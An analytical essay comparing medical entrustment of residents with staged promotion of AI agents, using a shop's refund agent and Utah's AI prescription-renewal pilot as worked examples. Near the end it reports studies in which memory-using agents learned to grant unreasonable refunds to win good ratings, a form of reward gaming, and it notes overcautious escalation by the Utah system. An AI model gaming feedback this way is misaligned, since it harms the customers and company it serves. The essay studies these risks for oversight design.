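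In a discussion paper published in August 2026, the FDA considers assessing the competence of generative AI devices in a way loosely modelled on how physicians train and qualify. It also suggests rating risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be, which resembles Patil and colleagues' grid. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the FDA's paper is not even draft guidance. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts about the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

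### Autonomy as a design choice

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang, defines five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer. The levels describe how the developer has designed the agent to work with people. A very capable agent can be at a low level because its developer makes it consult the user before each step, and a weak one can run alone on a simple task. The level therefore shows what the agent does without a person, but not whether it is wise to let it do so.

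Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to act, including the tools available. Requiring a clerk's approval lowers the refund agent's autonomy, while taking away its payment tool lowers its agency.

They propose *autonomy certificates* as a way to turn the levels into a control. A developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and evidence that it stays at or below a certain level. The body would run private tests, then issue a certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate. The certificate would cover a specific model, set of prompts and tools, and environment. Changing any of these could invalidate it, though renewal after a minor update might be quicker.

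One proposal is to determine an agent's level by measuring how much help it needs to reach a pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 95% on a test of 200 refund requests. Working alone, the agent gets 184 right (92%) and fails. The testers run it again with a clerk who only approves or rejects certain actions, and it gets 193 right (96.5%), which puts it at the approver level. If it had failed again, the clerk would have given more help in the next round.

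This resembles the Ottawa scale for surgeons in recording how much help the work took, and it has a similar weakness. The clerk in the test is presumably paying attention, while a clerk approving the hundredth payment of the day may not be. Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping". Like any single accuracy figure, the pass mark also doesn't show which errors remain, and all seven errors could involve forged receipts.

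### What each scheme would decide

The table leaves out Gin and colleagues, whose three qualities reappear in SCALES-AI.

| Scheme | What it entrusts | Evidence | Who decides | How authority ends or changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SCALES-AI* | One teaching task to one tool | Ratings of ability, integrity, benevolence and equity | Local raters, who score separately and then agree | New rating after a change or drift |
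| Patil and colleagues | A function in medical education | Local validation, then monitoring | The medical school, with a named owner for each activity | The school revises or retires the activity |
| Bressman and colleagues | Clinical functions for stated groups of patients | Tests, a supervised pilot, yearly retests | A licensing board, then each hospital | Probation, suspension or revocation; the hospital can also switch the model off |
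| Bergman and colleagues | A defined scope of care in one setting | Examinations and reviewed cases | A federal office | The licence runs out unless renewed |
| Feng and colleagues | A maximum level of autonomy for one configuration and environment | The developer's case and private tests | An outside certifier | A change to the agent or its environment can void the certificate |

An outside decision-maker is most useful where the deployer has strong reasons to promote an agent too soon, but it is slow and knows little about local conditions. A small shop with an agent that handles refunds is unlikely to have a licensing board to approve it, though the shop can still borrow the expiry date from Bergman, the link to one configuration from Feng and colleagues, and the separate scoring from SCALES-AI.

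### A refund agent described as an EPA

The shop can combine these using the eight-part description that medical educators write for an EPA. Most entries carry over easily, but "attitudes" does not, so the shop lists behaviour it can test instead.

| Part | Entry for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Title | Deciding and paying refund requests for goods bought on the shop's website |
| Specification and limitations | Includes checking the order and delivery records, deciding, replying and paying the original card. Excludes gift cards, threats of legal action and any change to a customer's address or card |
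| Risks in case of failure | Paying the wrong person; refusing or accusing an honest customer; disclosing personal details; repeating one wrong rule in hundreds of refunds |
| Most relevant competencies | Applying the policy, checking claims against records, writing clearly, recognising what to hand over |
| Knowledge, skills, attitudes and experience | The current policy in its instructions; successful tests with this payment system; reports that match the payment records; no attempts to get around a limit |
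| Sources of evidence | Drafts that at least three clerks have judged separately; secret test requests, each run several times; the number of refunds the shop later reversed |
| Supervision level | Different for small refunds, large refunds and suspected fraud |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or at once if the model, instructions, memory or tools change |

Under the last entry, an agent's authority would expire every time it wrote itself a memory note, so the shop would have to freeze the memory or test new notes in batches.

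The supervision levels use the rungs of the permission ladder.

| Type of request | Level | What the clerks do |
|---|---|---|
| Up to £20 on an order, no sign of fraud | Act, with review afterwards | Check a random sample before the 24-hour hold on payments ends |
| Above £20, no sign of fraud | Act after approval | Approve or refuse each payment |
| Suspected fraud, any amount | Draft | Investigate, decide and send the reply |

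Suspected fraud would probably get the highest number under Patil and colleagues' ordering, because an unreviewed mistake could mean accusing an honest customer. It is on the lowest rung of the shop's ladder. A certificate with a single maximum level would fit this agent badly, because the maximum would have to be high enough for small refunds and would then place no limit on what the agent does about fraud.

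The levels only protect the shop if each request ends up in the right row. The payment system can sort requests by amount. To catch fraud, the shop could use fixed warning signs, such as a receipt number that doesn't exist or a third claim from one address in a month, and let the agent flag other requests. The agent should be able to move a request to closer supervision but never to looser. Otherwise a customer could persuade it to ignore signs of fraud and pay the claim.

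Some fraud will still get through as small refunds. Suppose the shop gets 1,000 requests a week, of which 850 are small, 130 are large and 20 look suspicious. If 15 of the small ones are fraudulent but show no warning sign, and average £16, the shop loses £240 a week. Checking all 850 at 70p each would cost £595, and clerks would probably still miss some of the fraud. Checking could become worthwhile if word spread that small claims go through easily, so the shop should track how many it gets.

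The three types of request also produce evidence at very different speeds. An agent that gets 1% of its decisions wrong has about a 5% chance of getting 300 in a row right (0.99³⁰⁰), so 300 correct decisions in a row are fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, provided clerks can reliably recognise a wrong one. The shop would see 300 small requests in about two working days and 300 large ones in a little over two weeks. Seeing 300 cases of suspected fraud would take 15 weeks, which is longer than the 90 days after which the agent's authority expires, and the fraudsters may have changed their methods by then.

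## Utah's staged test of AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing a staged expansion of an AI system's permissions on real patients. In January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic, a telehealth company, could use the system to renew prescriptions, at first with a doctor approving every renewal and later without one. By the summer, doctors were still approving every renewal.

Normally only licensed professionals may prescribe. A 2024 Utah law lets the state's AI office suspend such rules for a limited time while a company tests a product. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms of the test of AI prescription renewals. The Office, Doctronic and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed the agreement in October 2025, although its title still includes the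 word "Draft".

### What the system may renew

A patient proves their identity on Doctronic's website and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks Surescripts, a national database of pharmacy records, to see whether a doctor has since changed the dose. It then asks the patient what the drug is for and whether it still works, and about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent illnesses. If nothing looks wrong, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it escalates the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

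The system can renew prescriptions only for the 192 drugs on an agreed list, many of them for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It may not start a new drug or change a dose. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list leaves out controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is not absolute, because the same memo proposes requiring laboratory results for four drugs on the list, including two blood thinners.

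### The three phases

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review | Rung of the permission ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy gets the prescription | Act after approval |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | Act, with review afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Act, with review afterwards, on a sample |

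Published accounts of these numbers differ. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, reports that doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and then about 10% of prescriptions. HLTH (2026) reports that they review the first 250 renewals in all, then 10%, then random audits. The signed agreement counts patients rather than renewals, uses a single count for all drugs, and requires doctors to review every decision in phase two. The state has since proposed changes to the agreement, but its published proposals would not alter these numbers.

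The drug list has nine classes, so 250 renewals in each would make 2,250 in total. Under the signed version, 250 patients are spread across 192 drugs, which is little more than one patient per drug, although some patients renew several. Phase one could end after including only a few patients on blood thinners.

The agreement also sets no minimum for the rates Doctronic must report, which are how often the system approves a request, how often doctors agree with it and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. The state has since said that the system must show "consistent safety" before phase two begins, but did not define the term. If doctors agreed with the system only 70% of the time, the Office could intervene, but the agreement would not require it to.

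### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report them as percentages without the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The last column below converts the percentages to counts for 250 requests, a number chosen for illustration.

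| Result | Share | Out of 250 requests |
|---|---|---|
| The system recommended renewal | 72% of requests | 180 |
| The first doctor agreed | 91% of recommendations | 164 |
| The first or a second doctor agreed | 97% of recommendations | 175 |
| The system escalated the case | 28% of requests | 70 |
| The doctor thought the escalation appropriate | 69% of escalations | 48 |
| The doctor thought it overly cautious | 31% of escalations | 22 |

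The 97% figure could not have been lower than the 91%. The second doctor reviewed only cases in which the first had wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, so the second opinion could turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse. In the example, the second doctor agrees with the system in 11 of 16 cases.

The published figures include no second opinions on the 164 renewals that the first doctor accepted, and a second doctor would probably have questioned some of them. If second doctors questioned 9% of all recommendations, as the first doctors did, each doctor would question 6% alone in addition to the 3% that both question. The two would then agree on renewal in only 85% of cases.

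The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, says that reviewers agree with the system as often as they agree with each other. That would be a good result, but the percentages aren't enough to confirm it because the second opinions cover only disputed cases.

The results look less reassuring as a test of whether the system escalates cases when it should. In the example, doctors saw a need for a closer look in 64 cases: the 48 appropriate escalations and the 16 recommendations that the first doctor questioned. The system failed to escalate those 16, or 25% of the total. If only the five recommendations that both doctors questioned count as failures, it missed 5 of 53, or about 9%. Which figure is fairer depends on whether the first doctors were right to want more information, and only checking what later happened to the patients could settle that.

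The reviewing doctors also worked from the information the system gathered. If the system didn't ask about a stomach ulcer and the patient didn't mention it, the doctor might well approve the renewal too.

Doctronic's own doctors did these reviews. A residency programme also rates its own trainees, but Doctronic stands to save money, because it can stop paying for a review of every renewal once the system reaches phase three. A doctor who agrees with a renewal or calls an escalation overly cautious strengthens the case for giving the system more autonomy. The doctors may still have judged fairly, and outside doctors could check this by grading a sample of the cases without seeing the system's recommendation or the first doctor's verdict.

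Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overly cautious escalations. If it does, the five-month results would describe an earlier configuration. The state, however, described overcaution as "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to its data sheet, quoted by TechTarget.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a page of updates, reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic rated none of the disagreements between its system and the doctors as riskier than "minor-to-moderate". An outside team found weaknesses by attacking the system, though the Office thinks the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely. The lack of incidents in phase one is weak evidence of how safely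 the system would work alone, because a doctor could stop any bad renewal before it reached the pharmacy.

### The critics and the state's replies

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They objected that they had learned of the agreement only once the system was live, and that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement. Without one, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, gives the example of a blood thinner that was safe when prescribed but can become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer.

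The next day, the state refused to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that medical specialists had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor checked every renewal. It invited the board to review the data with it. This is a fair answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but it doesn't address the objection to phases two and three, when patients will get renewals that no doctor has approved.

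The American College of Physicians (ACP) focused on those later phases in a joint letter to the board's chair, arguing that agreement rates alone do not establish that the system is safe for independent use. The five-month figures support this argument, since a system with a 91% agreement rate can still miss a quarter of the cases in which a doctor would want to know more.

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, is more sympathetic. Her commentary, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), describes the safeguards as meaningful. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* quotes her view that the pilot "deserves thoughtful analysis", given how hard it is for some patients to see a doctor. But she found little information about how well the system performs and no plan for independent evaluation.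 TechTarget also reports concerns that the contract is unclear about who is responsible for injuries and that a company may expand a system after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic hopes to add drugs, including some diabetes injections, once it has shown the system is safe.

The state has acted on several of these criticisms. It started an independent review, and Mello now sits on its healthcare AI advisory group. In its May memo, the Office objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewal decisions. The slides for the medical board list clearer liability terms among the changes to the pilot.

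The Office also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. For three drugs that prevent blood clots, it wanted the system to ask about signs of bleeding before every renewal and to escalate if the patient reported any. These patients would also have to see a doctor after about 90 days and then twice a year, much as pilots have to return to an instructor for review.

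The Office's recommendation on medical records fell short of what its critics wanted. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not a failing kidney or a recent pregnancy. The Office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their full records or have a free video visit, and ask those who decline both for their reason. It argued that a strict requirement would exclude many of the patients the pilot could help most, and that Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills without a full record. But it acknowledged that missing information matters most for long-term conditions, which the pilot mainly covers.

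### Where the pilot stands

Perrone reported in July that Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Seven months into the partnership, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one. In October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) listed Doctronic's pilot alongside those by Legion, Nolla and August AI. The agreement's 12 months ended later that month. Doctronic could request one extension of up to a year, but there seems to be no public notice that the Office granted it or that phase two has begun. No findings from the independent review seem to be public either.

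Utah has meanwhile gone further with other companies, in three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). This time the state announced outside evaluators along with the pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

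Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law for the 2027 session that the Office posted on 24 November. The draft would sort clinical AI into three classes. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed professional decides, a directive system acts before the review under an approved written protocol, and an integrated autonomous system acts without meaningful review. "Meaningful review" means that a professional evaluates the output for the individual patient before it reaches that patient. Doctronic's system fits the assistive class in phase one. In phase two, a doctor would look at every decision only afterwards, so the system would no longer get meaningful review.

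### Compared with promoting a resident

Utah's design has a lot in common with entrustment in medicine. The task has written limits, supervision is closest at the start, the system has to pass difficult cases to a doctor, and the permission expires. State officials have listed a "digital residency" among the ways they might license medical AI.

However, a residency programme would probably not treat 192 drugs as one activity. It could let a resident renew allergy tablets without supervision while a supervisor still approved renewals of blood thinners. Utah's phases move all the drugs forward together, so many good decisions about allergy tablets help to end the requirement for a doctor to approve blood thinners. The proposed checks for riskier drugs partly offset this. A simpler remedy would be to count patients separately for each class of drug, as some press accounts wrongly said Utah was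 doing.

The agreement doesn't require a minimum number of reviewing doctors either, so one doctor could review most of the 250 patients and miss the same drug interaction as the system every time. Even with no errors in 250 patients, the true error rate could still be about 1%.

Before the pilot, Doctronic's main evidence was a study its own scientists did of 500 urgent-care consultations. The system's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of them. But diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a drug still suits someone who has taken it for years. Bressman told Perrone that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. Phase one collects such data at low risk, but running the system on past renewal requests first, with no patient waiting for the result, would have been safer still.

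It is also unclear who decides on promotion. Under the Utah agreement, the system moves to the next phase after a certain number of patients, and the agreement does not name an equivalent of a competency committee or programme director. The state's letter says phase two depends on safety, so the Office, whose expertise is in AI policy, presumably decides. Perrone reports that none of the five AI specialists who oversee the programme is a doctor.

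A doctor's name may still appear on a renewal that the system issues alone. Under the agreement, the licensing division will not discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber, provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. Punishing someone for a decision they never saw would be harsh, but this exemption means that the name offers less assurance than a flight instructor's signature in a student's logbook. Patients can still sue Doctronic, which says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. Mello points out there that the courts have not yet worked out how to decide such claims.

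The agreement has no trigger for moving the system back a phase, whereas under the rules for hospital doctors a single serious incident can start a new review. The Office can demand a plan from Doctronic, add safeguards or end the pilot, but it would have to notice the problem first, which could take a while in phase three. If the system renews 2,000 prescriptions in a month and two are dangerous, doctors who review a random 5% have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of the two. Reviewing 10% raises that chance to only 19%.

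## Promotion when the agent does not learn from supervision

A resident who renewed 250 prescriptions with a doctor approving each one would probably get better at it. An AI system whose configuration stayed the same would not improve, although its supervisors would know more about how good it was. This difference affects what can justify a promotion.

1. A year of supervised work changes a resident, who practises the task and remembers corrections.
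2. A residency programme can therefore count improvement in favour of promotion. It can also accept some extra risk, because residents learn from working alone.
3. A year of supervised work leaves a frozen agent's model, instructions and memory as they were. It changes only what other people know about the agent.
4. A company therefore can't justify promoting a frozen agent by its improvement, or by what it will learn from having more freedom. It needs evidence that the agent has been good enough all along.

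Some real agents are not frozen, because they learn from stored corrections or from retraining. This is the obvious objection to the conclusion, since the third step is true by definition. But the same learning makes an agent's past record a worse guide to what it will do next.

### Trends, corrections and extra time

Suppose the refund agent gets 1% of simple requests wrong and 20% of complicated ones, such as returned gifts with no receipt. In January, 30% of the requests are complicated, and the clerks correct 6.7% of the agent's drafts. By March only 5% are complicated, and the clerks correct about 2%. A manager who saw these figures for a new clerk might reasonably conclude that the clerk was learning. But the agent hasn't changed, and next January its error rate will be back at 6.7%. A downward trend can also come from chance, or from clerks checking less carefully as they get used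 to the agent.

When a clerk corrects a frozen agent's draft, the correction helps that customer but doesn't prevent later errors. If someone adds the correction to the agent's instructions, the shop has to start a new record, at least for the kinds of request the change affects.

Keeping a resident at level 2 for another six months may correct the weakness that held the resident back. Six more months on the "act after approval" rung would provide protection and evidence, two of the three purposes of supervision, but would not teach the agent anything. If the shop already knows that the agent makes too many mistakes, more time on that rung won't reduce them.

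The benefits of promoting the agent are also smaller, because the shop gains only faster service and saved labour. Suppose checking a draft costs 70p and an uncaught error costs £40 on average. Even if the clerks catch every error, checking pays for itself only when more than 1.75% of drafts are wrong (0.70 / 40). For errors that cost £700 each, the break-even rate is 0.1%. The shop needs some assurance that the agent's error rate is below the relevant break-even rate before it stops checking.

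### What a clean record rules out

If an agent makes a serious error in a proportion *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance that *n* cases in a row contain no serious error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

An agent with a serious error rate above about 1.2% would have less than a 5% chance of completing 250 cases, the number of patients in Utah's first phase, without a serious error. An agent with a 1.2% rate would still make an average of 120 serious errors in 10,000 cases.

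Researchers who study the side effects of drugs use a shortcut called the rule of three. If nobody in a sample of *n* people had a particular side effect, the rule puts the upper bound on its rate at 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples of more than 30 people.

In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) apply the exact formula to AI agents. They criticise the common practice of promoting an agent after ten clean approvals, because ten approvals can't rule out an error rate as high as 25.9%.

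| Clean cases in a row | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Average errors in 10,000 cases at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 2,590 |
| 59 | 5% | 500 |
| 149 | 2% | 200 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 598 | 0.5% | 50 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 10 |

The bound shows how high the agent's error rate could be while still plausibly producing a clean record, which the shop needs to know when errors are expensive. It is not a forecast. If every error rate had seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of an error on the next case would be about 8% after ten clean cases and 0.4% after 250.

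On these figures, 250 clean cases are enough for errors that cost £40, because 1.2% is below the break-even rate of 1.75%. For errors that cost £700, the shop needs about 3,000. At its usual volumes, collecting them would take less than a month for small refunds, 23 weeks for large ones and nearly three years for suspected fraud.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) rightly concludes that if a deployment can't plausibly produce enough observations, the agent can't earn wider authority from its own record, however clean. Taneja and Weber go further for irreversible actions. They sort agents' actions into 33 classes and never let an agent do 13 of them unattended, because a good record doesn't make a deleted code repository recoverable.

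The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and representative. If 200 of the 250 requests concern the same faulty kettle, the agent has more or less answered one question 200 times. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for a side effect before concluding anything from its absence. Similarly, if clerks report no errors, it matters how thoroughly they looked for them.

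Taneja and Weber point out another problem with counting approvals. If a reviewer stops the bad actions and the software counts only the approved ones, a clean record is partly evidence about the reviewer. The shop needs to know how often the agent would go wrong without a reviewer. It can estimate this better by keeping all the agent's original proposals, including those a clerk rejected or changed, and counting the errors in them.

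### Mistakes that a fresh start would hide

Taneja and Weber's software resets the count to zero whenever a reviewer rejects an action, and requires a new clean run. This would make some sense for a resident, who may have learned from the mistake. A frozen agent doesn't change after a mistake, so resetting the count discards good evidence.

The rule also gives a poor agent unlimited attempts. The formula requires 29 clean cases in a row to rule out an error rate of 10%. Taneja and Weber calculate that an agent with exactly that error rate would pass after an average of 202 approvals. They treat this as the burden the rule imposes, but the rule was supposed to keep that agent from passing. By the same calculation, an agent that gets 15% of its cases wrong would also pass eventually, after an average of about 740 cases and 110 errors.

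They consider replacing the reset with a statistical method that keeps the earlier history, but prefer a rule that auditors can check by counting. The shop could still use a counting rule without the reset. One serious error in 250 cases gives an upper bound of about 1.9% on the serious error rate, compared with 1.2% for no errors. To lower the bound to 0.1% after one error, the shop would need about 4,700 cases in total, compared with 3,000 if there were no errors.

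### How long a record stays useful

A frozen agent has a clear advantage over a resident because its first 50 refunds are as informative as its latest 50, provided that its configuration and the mix of requests stay the same. The shop can therefore build up a long record. A resident's first 50 lumbar punctures are weak evidence of how the resident works two years later, so a committee has to rely mainly on recent ones. The formula also suits the agent better, because a resident's error rate changes during the count.

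Aviation already extends the use of machines in this way. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that the Airbus A320 family had made more than 62 million flights, while an aircraft type might make only a thousand test flights before certification. Those tests can't establish that the type will be safe for its whole lifetime, but they may give enough confidence to fly a small fleet for the first six months. If those months pass without a failure, that record supports flying a larger fleet for the next six. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), researchers have since worked out similar staged policies for self-driving vehicles.

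The shop could do the same with refunds. After 250 clean cases, it might let the agent pay the next 250 small refunds without approval. If the error rate were at its upper bound of 1.2%, these would contain an average of three errors, which would cost at most £60 under the £20 cap. If the clerks then check all 250 and find nothing wrong, the shop can allow 500 before the next full check.

Old cases count for less when conditions change, even if the agent doesn't. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has driven safely in autumn and winter and will now drive in the same city in spring and summer. In the example, an assessor is 90% confident that the new conditions are no more dangerous, and 1,000 driving situations without a failure in the old conditions count as about 120 in the new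 ones. More winter driving helps less and less, because it can't remove the doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

The exchange rate depends on the assumptions in the example, so the shop can't simply divide its own record by eight. The method also requires a reason to think that the new conditions are no worse. The shop might have such a reason when it moves from the Christmas rush to a quiet February, but not when it moves from a quiet month into the rush.

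The promotion can itself change the configuration, for instance when the shop connects a payment tool that the agent didn't have while it was drafting. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* tests agents as people add tools, written skills and specialist helper agents around an unchanged model. Some leading agents began to fail tasks they had previously solved. The shop could avoid part of this problem by giving the agent a dummy payment tool from the start. Promotion would then change only what happens when the agent uses it.

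### An improvement test for an agent that may not improve

Three months before their paper on clean runs, Weber and Taneja (2026) proposed a scheme that takes the comparison with human training much more literally. *The Digital Apprentice* describes an agent that learns a particular professional's way of working and earns its authority one skill at a time.

| Tier | What the agent may do | What the person does |
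|---|---|---|
| Pre-L0 | Observes people at work and produces nothing | Guides what the agent infers |
| L0 | Writes drafts in isolation | Reviews every draft before it takes effect |
| L1 | Prepares outputs for use | Approves each output before it takes effect |
| L2 | Acts independently under continuous monitoring | Steps in only for exceptions |

An agent needs only a person's authorisation to start drafting. For later promotions, the software divides its outputs for a skill into windows of equal size and calculates the correction rate for each:

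correction rate = outputs that a person had to correct / all outputs in the window

The rate in the latest window must be at or below a set limit and lower than the rate three windows earlier. If the organisation has a validated way of scoring quality, enough outputs must also reach a minimum score. A person must authorise the promotion, and the agent can never promote itself.

The software demotes a skill without a human decision if the correction rate rises too high or the requests differ too much from those the agent has handled before. To regain the higher level, the agent must meet all the conditions again and receive a new authorisation. This asymmetry is sensible, and Utah's agreement lacks it.

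The requirement to improve is the weak part. If the refund agent is frozen and so good that the clerks never need to correct it, its correction rate is 0 in every window. The rate can't fall any lower, so the agent can never be promoted. Now suppose the clerks correct 2% of the frozen agent's outputs on average, and each window contains 100 outputs. The number of corrections will vary by chance, and two windows will have the same number about 21% of the time. In the other 79%, either window is equally likely to have fewer, so the agent passes the improvement test about 40% of the time without having improved.

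| Steady correction rate of a frozen agent | Chance of passing one improvement test |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.5% | 27% |
| 2% | 40% |

Within this range, an agent that needs more corrections is more likely to pass. An agent that fails can also try again. By the end of the sixth window, the agent with a 2% correction rate has had three independent chances, and the probability that it has passed at least once is 78%.

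The limit on the correction rate would still keep out very bad agents, and a sensible manager could refuse to authorise one that passed by luck. But for a frozen agent, the improvement test adds only noise, and it blocks the best candidates. Even an agent that learns could be blocked if it reached zero corrections and stayed there for a few windows before anyone considered promoting it.

Weber and Taneja's pilot measured the quality of outputs, not the promotion rule, so it doesn't address this. An AI judge scored answers to 40 to 60 prompts in each test and gave higher marks after the system had organised an expert's methods and style into reference material. Weber and Taneja do recognise that a low correction rate may mean a reviewer has stopped checking, and they recommend planting occasional errors.

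For a frozen agent, a better promotion rule requires a low error rate but not a falling one. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI, promotes a system after three, five or eight work cycles, depending on the tier, if its error rate is below a limit and it has made no critical error. Any team member can demote it without formal approval. The minimum should be set in cases rather than cycles, though, because a quiet team might handle only 20 cases in three cycles. Even if the system made no errors in those 20 cases, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 14%.

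### Agents that learn from feedback

Weber and Taneja can reply to the no-learning argument that their agent is meant to change with use. The software stores each correction and retrieves it when a similar request comes in, which can change the agent's output within hours. Once enough corrections have accumulated, the organisation can retrain the model on them, and rejects the new version if quality scores fall.

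Storing lessons from supervision as written rules can work. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested agents on 97 banking tasks, each with a simulated customer, and repeated every task four times. After each attempt, some agents were told only whether they had succeeded. Others were also given the correct sequence of actions when they failed. Both groups could save a written rule for next time, while a third group kept no memory. All the agents could search the bank's policy documents.

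With the model Mistral Large, agents without memory solved about six tasks in every round. Agents that received corrections went from nine tasks in the first round to 23 in the fourth, and those that were told only whether they had succeeded went from five to 14. With Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, corrections raised the number of tasks solved from 26 to 48. The agents without memory did not improve, as the no-learning argument implies for a frozen agent, but the other results show that an operator can improve an agent's performance without retraining the model.

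Tablan and colleagues work for a company that makes the memory system, and their test favoured it in two ways. The feedback was always correct, whereas a clerk may be wrong about the policy. The same tasks also came back three times, so the study shows learning about recurring situations but doesn't test learning about new ones.

Independent evidence is more mixed. *SCLATE* (2026), a test platform for learning agents, found that every memory set-up beat having no memory for all ten models tested. But adding a separate memory system to the agent software's built-in one lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons.

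*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on sequences of related problems, such as questions about an unfamiliar database. Scores might rise because the later problems are easier, so it ran each system twice on the same problems, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh on each problem, and counted only the difference. The best system, which just kept its whole history in context, gained 25.4% of the improvement available to it and did better than the purpose-built memory systems. Some memories made agents perform worse, for example when an agent held on to beliefs about a database after its structure had changed.

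Newer models learn better from practice. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that when the research group Epoch AI had models play a board game ten times, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first to improve substantially. Companies may therefore find it increasingly worthwhile to let agents learn at work. The assumption that an agent does not learn will then be true only where someone has chosen to prevent it from learning.

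### When learning makes the record out of date

An agent that learns could in principle earn promotion by improving, as a resident does. But a somewhat different version of the agent handled its earlier cases, and learning doesn't always make it better. Tablan and colleagues' agent, using Mistral Large and given corrections, failed 35% of the tasks it had solved in the previous round. With Claude Sonnet 5, it failed 17%, compared with 30% without memory, so memory can make an agent either more or less consistent.

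*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated customer service agent that saved its past experiences. The agent dealt with customers for 100 rounds and took ten safety tests after every tenth round. Its results were stable until round 60, when they collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating for it, and begun to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings.

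A committee looking at the first 50 rounds would have had no warning. This was one run with an older model, and ten tests give only a rough measure. In a larger set of experiments, Shao and colleagues wrote memories of past experiences and gave them to seven models. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro copied what had earned good feedback before, against the interests of the customer or the company. None of the models did so without the memories. Because the researchers designed the memories to mislead, the result shows that models are susceptible to bad lessons but not how often they would meet them at work. Telling the models to treat memories as references, not rules, reduced the average rate of this behaviour from 71.8% to 51.4%.

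A resident can also learn the wrong lesson from a grateful patient, but the resident has other experience to weigh against it and colleagues who may notice the new habit. An agent could apply one bad note to several hundred refunds before the next weekly sample. The note may also affect unrelated work. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) warns that a rule learned from one kind of programming task can spread to others through a shared memory, and recommends tracking how each accepted update affects later performance.

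Retraining changes the agent less often but more thoroughly, and a retrained model needs a new record like any other new version. Shao and colleagues found that several models became less safe as they trained on tasks they generated themselves, even when the training material was harmless. Training on clerks' corrections might be less risky because people choose the material, but corrections that mostly turned refusals into refunds could still teach a model to be too generous.

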